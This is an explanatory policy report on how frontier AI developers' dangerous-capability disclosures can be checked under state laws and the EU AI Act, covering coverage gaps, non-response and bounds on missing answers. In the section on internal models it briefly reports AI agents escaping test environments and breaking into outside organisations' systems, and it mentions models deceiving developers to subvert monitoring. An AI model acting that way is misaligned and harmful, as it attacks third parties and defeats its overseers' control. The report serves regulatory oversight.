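# Verifying AI developers' disclosures of dangerous capabilities

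## What developers must disclose, and what it means to check it

The small number of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models are usually called frontier developers. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws requiring them to report what their models can do, what risks the models pose and which serious incidents have occurred. The three states use the same thresholds, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). In all three, a company is a frontier developer if the training of its model used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large frontier developer, with heavier duties, if its yearly revenue also exceeds $500 million. The developers write the reports themselves, and the laws deal much less fully with how anyone else could establish that the reports are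 true.

### Dangerous capabilities and how developers test for them

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could contribute to large-scale harm. The state laws cover these capabilities under the term "catastrophic risk". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or extortion without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. New York and Illinois use the same definition. All three laws exclude risk from information that anyone could find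 in much the same form elsewhere, so assessing a model means working out what it adds to sources such as libraries and search engines.

Suppose a developer fears that its next model could help someone make a biological weapon. It first writes down a threshold, the level of capability at which it would treat the risk as serious. The threshold might be that the model would enable someone with an undergraduate degree in biology to produce a known pathogen that they could not produce without it. The developer can't test this directly, because that would mean having someone make the pathogen, so it runs proxy tests called capability evaluations. It might ask the model several hundred questions about failed laboratory procedures. It might also ask two groups of novices to plan a harmless procedure of similar difficulty, one group with the model and one without.

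The score depends a good deal on how hard the testers try. A model that gets one attempt at each question, has no tools and refuses half the questions will look weaker than the same model with many attempts, a search tool and its refusals trained away. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do. Suppose the model answers 61% of the questions correctly, and the developer decided beforehand that any score under 75% is safely below the threshold. On the day of release, the developer publishes a system card, the document that accompanies a model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. The card includes the sentence "The model does not reach our biological-weapons threshold."

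A reader of the card has to trust that the questions resemble the real task, that the elicitation was serious, that 75% was a sensible cutoff, and that the model tested was the model on sale. The developer also set the threshold. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they define and assess thresholds but sets none itself, so two companies could truthfully publish the same sentence about models of quite different ability.

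### What the laws require

The four regimes require similar documents. The developer writes a framework describing its general method for managing catastrophic risk, reports on each new model at release, tells the authority about risks from models it uses internally, and reports incidents. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, groups the European Union's AI Act with the state laws because parts of it also require developers to assess and document their own risks.

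| Law | Framework | Report on each model | Risk from internal use | Incidents | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | On the developer's website; yearly review | On the website, no later than release | Summary to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | To the same office within 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 |
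| New York, RAISE Act | As in California, but "in detail" | As in California | Summary to an office in the Department of Financial Services every three months, or on an agreed schedule | To the same office within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California, from 1 January 2028 | As in California, with risk summaries in machine-readable form | Summary to the state's emergency management agency every three months, or on an agreed schedule | To the agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027, in part 2028 |
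| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | To the European Commission's AI Office, under the Code | Model report to the AI Office, no later than release, under the Code | No separate quarterly summary | To the AI Office "without undue delay"; the Code sets first deadlines of 2 to 15 days by severity | Duties apply since 2 August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |

All three states require a developer to report an incident to an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

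Only large developers must provide the framework and the internal-use summaries. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model, which the states call a transparency report, but the basic version need not discuss danger. It gives the developer's website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue, too little to count as large, could therefore comply fully without mentioning biological weapons. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card containing all this meets the requirement.

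The public also sees less than the authorities do. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public-records requests in all three states, and developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the redactions, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts, which make up the model itself) and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass also counts, though it would probably be public already. The only incident a developer must report before anyone gets hurt is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test built to provoke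 this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Incident reports will therefore be few, and they cannot replace checks on what developers write about capabilities.

The differences between the states are small, but they matter. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each element of its framework. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which gives a regulator somewhat stronger grounds for objecting to a thin document. In New York and Illinois, the state must also agree to any departure from the quarterly schedule, while in California the developer need only specify a reasonable alternative and give notice. New York and Illinois also require a disclosure statement, which must be renewed every two years in New York and every year in Illinois.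 This statement is closer to a registration, since it covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts but no model capabilities.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also requires a yearly independent audit from 2028. The duty to have a framework starts in 2028 too, but the Act sets no separate start date for the transparency report and the internal-use summaries, so on a plain reading those duties begin when the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. For a year, a large developer in Illinois would therefore have to summarise assessments under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This may matter little in practice, since California already requires the framework.

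The European regime differs more. The AI Act's heaviest duties fall on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a status the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the models against theft and misuse, and report serious incidents. The voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 gives the details, and a company that does not sign it must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Providers send the fuller documents to the AI Office and publish summaries where necessary, so the main reader of a disclosure in Europe is the regulator. The Act also lets the Commission evaluate models itself, a power that none of the three state laws gives to a state authority.

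### Whether federal law has overtaken the states

Of the California, New York and Illinois laws, only California's was in operation by early December 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Wiley, 2026) reports that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December that states were still acting without comprehensive federal legislation. Of the three panellists it covered, a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate did not expect such a law within a year. The third, who heads a technology trade association, expected some movement but doubted how comprehensive any law would be.

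The federal executive has tried other routes. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists a December 2025 executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, a March 2026 White House legislative framework, and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July. None of these is a statute. President Trump also signed an order in June creating a government review of new frontier models, but developers take part voluntarily, according to Latham & Watkins.

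The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced on 23 July 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, could change this. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, and would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The three state laws cover these same subjects. On 19 November, however, Trahan released an outline of a revision that would preserve state laws more protective than the bill. The full text had not appeared by the end of the month, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. All three state laws already allow a developer to meet the incident-reporting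 duty by following an equivalent federal standard once the state has designated one.

### Disclosure, evaluation, verification, audit

People use these four words loosely, which causes a lot of confusion about what the new laws achieve. The invented system card's claim that the model does not reach the developer's biological-weapons threshold helps show how the words differ.

The sentence is a disclosure, meaning a statement about a model's capabilities or risks that a developer publishes or files with an authority. The several hundred laboratory questions and the trial with novices are evaluations. An evaluation produces a score, and concluding "does not reach" from a score of 61% requires a further judgement. An evaluation carried out by outsiders is not necessarily a check on the developer. If the developer picks the testers, gives them a particular version of the model for a week and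 decides what to publish, it still controls most of the evidence.

Verification means using evidence the developer does not control to establish whether a disclosure is true. A government laboratory that tested the model the developer sells, using its own unpublished questions and elicitation methods, would verify the disclosure, or at least much of it. An employee with the full test results could also supply evidence, and SB 53 protects employees with safety responsibilities who report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk.

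An audit is a structured examination in which someone other than the developer uses non-public information to check whether claims are true or rules are met. In the example, an auditor would read the test logs, find out which version of the model the testers used, ask who chose the 75% cutoff and when, and compare the internal results with the published summary. An audit may not amount to verification, because an auditor who reads only what the developer wrote can confirm that the card matches the files but not whether the files describe the model correctly.

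A developer can also pass a compliance audit when its disclosure is false. Illinois's auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's disclosure section, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts any statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. California and New York have the same exemption. If the developer's testers honestly used elicitation that seemed adequate at the time, but the model could in fact walk a novice through the work, the sentence in the system card is false and an auditor could still correctly report that the developer has complied. The exemption is defensible as a rule about blame, since the science of testing is young and honest mistakes will be common. But a clean compliance report doesn't establish that the system card is true, which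 is what its readers are likely to want to know.

Matt Schruers, the trade association head on Keith's panel, made the related point that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure, and against what standard. He has an interest in the answer, but he is right that an audit needs a standard, and at present the main one is the framework each developer writes for itself.

### The argument for "trust but verify"

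California's law, SB 53, followed Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a more demanding bill on frontier models. Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to propose something workable. Its final report, published in June 2025, recommended an approach it called "trust, but verify". In July, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced amendments to SB 53 based on that recommendation. California Assembly staff described the resulting bill as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, relying on transparency to ensure safety.

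The first of the argument's two premises is that developers should do the reporting because they have the expertise. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, but delay may leave society exposed to serious risks. The report argues that SB 53 eases this dilemma by trusting companies, which have much of the relevant technical knowledge, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. John Bailey of the centre-right American Enterprise Institute similarly argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

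The developer seems well placed to know what its model can do, because it has the model before anyone else does, along with the training records and the staff who know the model's strengths. But it may not know everything relevant. For example, it may be mediocre at judging what a would-be poisoner finds difficult.

The second premise is that developers gain from favourable reports, so someone else must check them. Under the state laws, a large developer must apply the mitigations its framework describes when a model crosses a threshold, and it breaks the law if it does not follow its own framework. A finding of "below threshold" therefore spares the developer those mitigations, and the person who decides how many more weeks to spend on elicitation works for that developer. This can bias the results even if nobody lies, because testers may stop looking a little sooner when the answer is convenient.

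It is less clear how strongly the incentive distorts reports in practice, and there is some evidence against such distortion. The Working Group drew on the companies' own reporting for its finding of "concerning capability jumps across threat categories", which Wiener quotes, so developers at least sometimes publish bad news about their models. In SB 53, the legislature complained that not all developers were reporting consistently and sufficiently, which is a milder charge than dishonesty. The second premise requires only that a reader cannot tell from a favourable report whether the model is safe or the testing was lax.

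The two reports carry less combined weight than two independent endorsements would. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the Working Group's three leaders, also co-wrote the Carnegie report and has since joined Anthropic, a frontier developer. Another co-author now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the disclosures. These ties don't make the argument wrong, but it is better to treat it as one argument and judge it on its premises.

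SB 53 leaves most of the verification of industry claims for later, although Singer and colleagues write that the approach empowers government bodies to verify them. The law bans false statements, protects employees and requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports. It does not require audits or give the state power to test a model or demand the evidence behind a system card. Singer and colleagues themselves write that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

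### Five ways a disclosure system fails

Between a dangerous capability and a public authority that knows about it, things can go wrong at five points.

1. The developer is not covered. Its model or its revenue falls below the legal line, or it works somewhere the law does not reach, and it owes nobody a sentence about biological weapons.
2. The developer is covered but does not answer. It files nothing, or it files a report that omits the biological part. An authority can only notice this if it knows who should have filed. Illinois will publish a list of the large developers that have registered, but the list cannot show who ought to be on it.
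3. The developer reports vaguely. "We assessed biological risk and found it acceptable" names no test, score or threshold, so no later finding could show it to be false.
4. The developer reports wrongly. The card gives 61% where better elicitation would have given 85%, whether through haste, honest error or intent.
5. Nobody ever checks. The sentence in the card may be true, but a false one would look exactly the same, and an authority in that position cannot even say how common the fourth failure is.

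## Developers who are not covered and developers who do not answer

A regulator may have no report from a developer because of what survey statisticians call undercoverage, meaning that the developer is missing from the regulator's list, or non-response, meaning that a listed developer has stayed silent or skipped questions. Reminders and fines can get answers only from developers the regulator knows about, so undercoverage needs a different remedy.

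### Models just under the line

The American laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A common rule of thumb estimates this figure by multiplying six by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. By this rule, a model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text takes 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it would take 1.02 × 10²⁶, just over. The two models would probably be almost indistinguishable in use, but a company whose largest model was the first would have no duties under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so EU law would cover both models.

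The argument for still using compute is that a developer can calculate it before training starts, while a model's capabilities are unknown until someone tests it. A capability threshold would also be circular, because it would depend on developers having already run the tests that the law is meant to make them report.

Compute is only a loose guide to capability, and it becomes a worse one as better methods let developers reach the same capability with less of it. SB 53 partly anticipates this by counting compute spent on later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. It also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to change the definitions, though the legislature would still have to act on the recommendation. The EU can respond faster because the Commission can designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold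 as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it. However, someone first has to bring the model to the Commission's attention.

Distillation is a harder case. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model is often much more capable than its own training compute would suggest. On a plain reading, SB 53 counts the compute a developer uses to modify an existing model, but not the compute used to train a separate teacher model. A company that distilled a rival's model could therefore have a dangerous model without being required to report it.

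The revenue threshold leaves a different gap. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, including that of affiliated companies, so a company whose revenue rises from $400 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 doesn't become a large developer until 2028. Money from investors doesn't count as revenue. A company that spends everything on research and sells nothing could therefore raise several billion dollars, train a model well over the compute line and still owe only the basic transparency report. Legislators wanted to spare small companies the paperwork, but revenue is a poor guide to what a model can do.

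### Foreign developers and internal models

The amended EU AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the Commission's first formal requests for information went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, which is some evidence that the law reaches foreign developers in practice. A developer that offers nothing in Europe is not covered. The American definitions of a frontier developer don't depend on nationality, but a state attorney general would struggle to enforce a filing duty against a company with no staff, assets or customers in the state.

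Models that a company uses only internally are more troubling, because the most capable model may well be one that nobody outside the developer has seen. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party, but access given mainly for development or evaluation does not count. A model that only the developer's own engineers use therefore never needs a public report. A large developer must still cover such a model in its confidential summaries, but a smaller one does not have to report anything about it unless a reportable incident occurs.

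EU law also exempts some models that are not on the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The AI Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, also exempt a provider's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and people's rights are unaffected. Lawyers could dispute whether a model that writes most of the code for its successor is "essential" to a product.

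According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, companies must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The AI Office should therefore hear about such a model before release, even if most of the duties come later. But this again relies on developers to report themselves, and a company that doesn't plan to sell the model in Europe can reasonably say it has nothing to report.

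Incidents in the summer of 2026 showed why the research exclusion matters. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that in July an agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then revealed that three of its models under test had broken into the systems of three organisations. Models are most likely to fall under the exclusion during testing. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that both companies had reported their incidents to the AI Office. A less cooperative developer could have argued that the exclusion allowed it not to report an incident involving an unreleased model.

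### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

The United States nearly had a federal system that would have closed some of these gaps. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department, in Executive Order 14110, to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use" models. The order defined these as broadly trained models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing serious risks to security, the economy or public health.

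The job fell to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls and also surveys the defence industry. Its legal authority came from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, as the bureau set out in its *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The Act is a strong basis for collecting information because it lets the government issue subpoenas, inspect books and premises and take sworn testimony, and it expressly covers studies of whether American industry can supply the national defence.

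The proposal used the same 10²⁶ threshold that the states later adopted, but applied it at a different point. A US company would have had to tell the bureau each quarter if it was training a model over the threshold or planned to do so within six months. The requirement covered internal models from the start, because it applied whether or not the company meant to release the model. Owners of computing clusters would also have had to report if their clusters could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second for AI training and had fast enough internal networking. Their reports could have revealed a developer that had not reported itself.

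After a company notified the Bureau of Industry and Security, the bureau would send it questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions would cover training activities, the cybersecurity protecting them, who owned and held the model's weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. The bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) gave helping with cyberattacks and making it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction as examples of what the red-teaming should look for.

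Under one provision, a company that had reported once but had nothing to report in a later quarter would have had to confirm this, and keep confirming it for seven quarters. The bureau could then have distinguished companies that had nothing to report from those that had failed to report, at least among companies it already knew about.

The bureau had run a pilot survey earlier in 2024, probably the first compulsory questionnaire on dangerous capabilities anywhere. In its announcement, the bureau did not say how many companies it had asked, how many had answered or which questions they had skipped. It expected the full rule to cover no more than about 15 companies, so even two or three refusals would have left a large gap in the results. Comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and the bureau never issued a final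 rule.

The proposal applied only to US persons, so it could not have reached a foreign laboratory working abroad. It would also have left each company to decide for itself whether it had crossed the threshold.

### Chemical sites that had to declare themselves

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a programme the Department of Homeland Security ran from 2007, show how badly self-declaration can go wrong. The department published a list of about 300 chemicals with a threshold quantity for each. Any site holding more than that quantity had to fill in an online questionnaire, which the department used to decide which sites were high-risk and needed a security plan. Tens of thousands of sites responded, so the programme appeared to be working.

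On 17 April 2013, a fertiliser depot in the town of West, Texas, caught fire and exploded, killing 15 people. The depot held ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can also be used to make bombs, in amounts far above the threshold for the questionnaire. Its owners had never filled in the questionnaire, and the department did not have the depot on its list, although the owners had told the state of Texas that they might hold up to 270 tons of the chemical.

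The depot might have exploded even if it had filed, because the federal programme was meant to stop terrorists from stealing or attacking chemicals and did not set fire-safety rules. But the explosion revealed that a site could hold a large amount of a listed chemical for years without the department noticing.

The Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Actions Needed to Improve Federal Oversight of Facilities with Ammonium Nitrate* (2014) that nobody knew how many sites in the country held the chemical. Department of Homeland Security data showed about 1,300 sites with reportable amounts. When the office compared federal data with state records in Texas and Alabama, it found sites in the state records that were missing from the federal list. Some of these may have had no duty to file, because the state and federal rules had different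 thresholds and exemptions. Officials couldn't tell which sites were exempt and which had failed to report without visiting or contacting them.

In 2015, the office checked the listed sites' reports about themselves. Each site that could release a toxic gas had to calculate how far the gas might spread. The office estimated that more than 2,700 of about 6,400 such sites (44%) had got the distance wrong. A response rate would have counted them as successes because they had responded. The programme ended in July 2023, when Congress let its legal authority lapse.

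AI regulators have an easier search than the chemical programme, which had to find small depots scattered over a continent. Training a frontier model takes so much computing that very few organisations can do it, and there are records of chip sales, data centres and electricity use. Those records could reveal developers missing from a list, as the Texas records could have revealed the depot.

### What making an answer compulsory does

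A developer on the list may still not answer. Population surveys provide the best evidence on how much a legal duty to answer helps, because statistical agencies have run much the same survey with and without such a duty.

The US Census Bureau sends the American Community Survey, a long questionnaire, to a sample of households every month, and the law requires them to answer. Some members of Congress objected to this requirement, and Congress had the bureau test a voluntary version in March and April 2003. The bureau told some households that answering was voluntary and compared their response with that of households told it was compulsory. At the time, the bureau first mailed the questionnaire, then phoned households that had not replied, and finally sent interviewers to a sample of those that still had not.

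When answering was voluntary, the share of households replying by post fell by more than 20 percentage points. Phone calls and visits recovered much of the loss, but they cost far more than post, and the bureau estimated that a voluntary survey of the same reliability would cost at least $59 million more a year. Households that answered voluntarily skipped about as many questions as those that answered under a legal duty.

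Canada then made the change nationwide. In 2006, a compulsory long census form went to one household in five, and about 94% responded. In 2011, the government replaced it with the voluntary National Household Survey. Statistics Canada sent this to about one household in three to make up for expected refusals, and 68.6% responded. The larger sample offset the lost responses but could not correct for differences between the people who answered and those who did not. The agency withheld results for about a quarter of the country's municipalities, mostly small ones, because too much data was missing. Canada made the form compulsory again in 2016, and the response rate rose to 97.8%. This before-and-after comparison is unusually clear, but it was not an experiment, so other changes may have contributed.

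These figures shouldn't be applied directly to AI developers. Most households that ignore a survey do so because it is tedious. A developer has more staff to answer questions, but also more reason not to, since its answers could harm it.

Annual returns under the Biological Weapons Convention are closer in subject. Since 1987, member states have promised to file yearly declarations on matters such as high-security laboratories, unusual disease outbreaks and past weapons programmes. The promise is political rather than legal, and a state that files nothing faces no penalty. In most years, fewer than half of the member states have filed, and the share reached about half only in the early 2020s. Many governments also restrict who may read their returns. But since 1991 the forms have included a "nothing to declare" option, which makes it possible to tell a state with no relevant laboratories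 from one that ignored the request.

About half of states file, but a state that doesn't file isn't necessarily hiding something. Many small countries have no biodefence programme and only a handful of officials to handle all their treaty paperwork. This also weakens the system, because a state that is hiding something can fail to file without standing out from the many, mostly innocent states that don't file either.

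### Voluntary questions to AI companies

Two private projects send AI developers questions that no law requires them to answer. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. For the May 2024 edition, the researchers asked 19 developers for reports, and 14 took part. The average score was 58.

For the December 2025 edition, the researchers also scored companies that had not prepared a report, using public information, and the average fell to about 40. The industry may have become much more secretive, but the researchers had also changed the questions and the set of companies, and the 2024 average covered only developers willing to take part. Companies that answer a transparency questionnaire are likely to be more transparent than those that don't, so an average over them will tend to overstate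 the industry's transparency.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, also sends companies a questionnaire for its AI Safety Index and has panellists grade them on their safety practices. The winter 2025 edition graded eight companies, not all of which returned the questionnaire. The panellists could grade those that didn't from public material, but the answers to many of the questions about internal practice are not public. A low grade for a company that did not respond may therefore reflect poor practice, poor disclosure or both.

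### The AI Office's requests of August 2026

The first large test of compulsory questions to AI companies began in Europe three weeks after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Published accounts differ on when it began and whether the companies had to answer, but the law and the timing of the reports settle both points.

The requests went out on Monday 24 August 2026, the date given in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. A briefing on the legal site Mondaq gives Saturday 29 August, but Borak reported on 26 August that the companies had already been sent their requests. Also on 26 August, Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers that week (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Mondaq's date may come from Virkkunen's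 LinkedIn post about the requests that weekend.

The companies had to answer the AI Office's August requests, although each letter was titled "Simple request for information". The title caused confusion because in other parts of EU law a company may usually ignore a simple request but must answer one made by formal decision. Mondaq explains that the AI Act also makes this distinction, but for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises, meaning products built on models. The August requests concerned the models themselves, which fall under the European Commission's *Article 91*. That article does not distinguish between simple and formal requests, and provides that the provider "shall supply the information requested". Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, failing to comply with such a request is a ground for a fine.

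Euractiv adds that the Commission would send a second request to a company that does not reply before fining it. The AI Office may well plan to do this, but neither article requires it. A letter was also not an accusation, since the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to use its information powers before it opens proceedings.

It is less clear how many companies received questions about dangerous capabilities. The Commission's spokesman said that more than 30 companies received requests about either safety or copyright. Euractiv and Mondaq both give that figure for the copyright requests, which went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not engaged with informal questions about copyright. The safety requests went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen said that not every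 provider received one, because the Commission was already in close contact with some of them. The Commission has withheld the recipients' names. TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reports the spokesman's explanation that these were only "simple requests for information" and that dialogue with all the companies was continuing.

The copyright requests also show how hard it is to tell why a document is missing. A company that has not published a training-data summary may be breaking the law, or it may have released its model before August 2025, in which case the AI Act gives it until August 2027 to comply. An outsider who counted missing summaries would mix the two groups.

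In November, Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had replied to the safety questions and that the AI Office was analysing the answers. She said the questions had gone to the largest companies and covered outside testing and monitoring after release. She did not say how many companies had replied or whether any had skipped a question. Her statement does not establish a 100% response rate, because nobody outside the Commission can calculate a rate without knowing how many companies were asked, how many replied and how many replies were complete.

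On Friday 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their incidents. According to a spokesperson cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their practices since. Virkkunen said that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The question about the number of incidents suggests that the reports filed so far covered separate cases and that the Commission could not tell whether any were missing.

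### Silence and exemption in New York City

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law applies to employers that use software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and each employer judges whether its own tool does.

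For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires, much as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The researchers rightly did not call this a compliance rate of about 5%, because an employer with nothing on its website might be breaking the law, might use no such software, or might use it and have decided that a human makes the real decision. An outsider could not tell these cases apart, so the absence of documents showed neither compliance nor violation, which is what the title refers to. Employers also had a reason not to publish, because an audit showing unequal results could invite a discrimination lawsuit, while publishing nothing rarely had any consequence.

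The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible New York City department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

The same ambiguity would arise if a state received no transparency report from a company known to train large models. The company might be in breach, just under the threshold, or over it with a model it has not deployed. This is true even though there are far fewer AI developers than New York employers, and whether a model exceeds 10²⁶ operations is much more clear-cut than whether software "substantially assists" a decision. Requiring every company above some much lower level of computing to file a short statement of its status, even if only "below the threshold", would distinguish these cases with very little extra work. The Commerce Department's seven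 quarters of negative reports and the "nothing to declare" form for biological weapons both work this way.

### What the answers show when some are missing

Suppose a regulator asks 12 developers whether any of their models has crossed a threshold for help with biological weapons. Nine answer, and two of the nine say yes. If those nine answers are accurate, between two and five of the 12 developers have a model that has crossed the threshold, depending on the three that did not answer.

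Two of the nine developers who answered said they had crossed the threshold, and three did not answer, so the true share is between 2 in 12 (17%), if none of the three has crossed it, and 5 in 12 (42%), if all three have. The nine answers cannot narrow this range. The usual figure of 22%, or two divided by nine, assumes that the three silent developers resemble the nine who answered, which is uncertain. The economist Charles Manski developed the general method, which gives the range that is possible without assumptions about the missing answers. If a regulator asks *N* developers, *R* answer and *K* say yes, the true share lies between *K*/*N* and (*K* + *N* − *R*)/*N*. The width of the range is always the share that did not answer, here 3 in 12.

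Statistical agencies usually adjust for non-response. If young renters reply less often, for example, the agency gives more weight to those who do. This works tolerably well with thousands of households, but there are too few similar companies to stand in for a frontier developer that does not answer. Weighting also produces an average, whereas an official worried about biological weapons mostly wants to know which developers have crossed the danger threshold.

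Further assumptions or further gaps change the range:

| Situation | Developers that may have crossed the threshold |
|---|---|
| 12 asked, 9 answer, 2 say yes | 2 to 5 of 12 |
| The same, assuming silent developers are at least as likely to have crossed as those who answered | 3 to 5 of 12 |
| The same as the first row, but one of the 9 skipped this question | 2 to 6 of 12 |
| The same as the first row, but 3 more developers are missing from the list | 2 to 8 of 15 |

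The assumption in the second row is plausible, because a developer with bad news has more reason to keep quiet. Of the developers who answered, 22% had crossed the threshold. If the assumption holds, at least 22% of the three silent developers had too, which means at least one. But the assumption could be wrong, since a company might also stay silent because its lawyers object to the request, or because it is very small and nobody opened the letter.

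All four ranges also assume that the answers are true. If the seven developers who answered "no" tested their models poorly, the upper limit could be even higher.

Following up with silent developers is unusually worthwhile when there are so few, because each reply narrows the range by a twelfth, whatever the answer. The regulator doesn't know that the three unlisted developers in the last row exist, so it would report 2 to 5 of 12 and have no reason to think the range too narrow.

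## What a written disclosure can and cannot show

Even if all 12 developers in the example file full reports with the regulator, any of those reports could still be too vague to test, leave something out, be honestly mistaken or be knowingly false. A reader with only the document can recognise vagueness and will notice some omissions, but can hardly ever tell an honest mistake from a lie.

### Four faults in a filed report

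In the invented system card, the model answered 61% of the laboratory questions correctly, below the developer's cutoff of 75%. If the card said only that the developer "found the biological risk acceptable", it would be too vague to test. If it gave the 61% but left out a second run in which the model had a search tool and scored 79%, that would be an omission. If the testers believed 61% was the model's best, but poor elicitation had lowered the score, the figure would be an honest mistake. If the logs showed 85% and someone knowingly entered 61%, it would be a deliberate falsehood.

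The public would see the same card in the last three cases. A checklist helps a little with omissions, because a reader can use it to notice that a card gives no scores for human experts. But it won't reveal a second run that the developer didn't mention.

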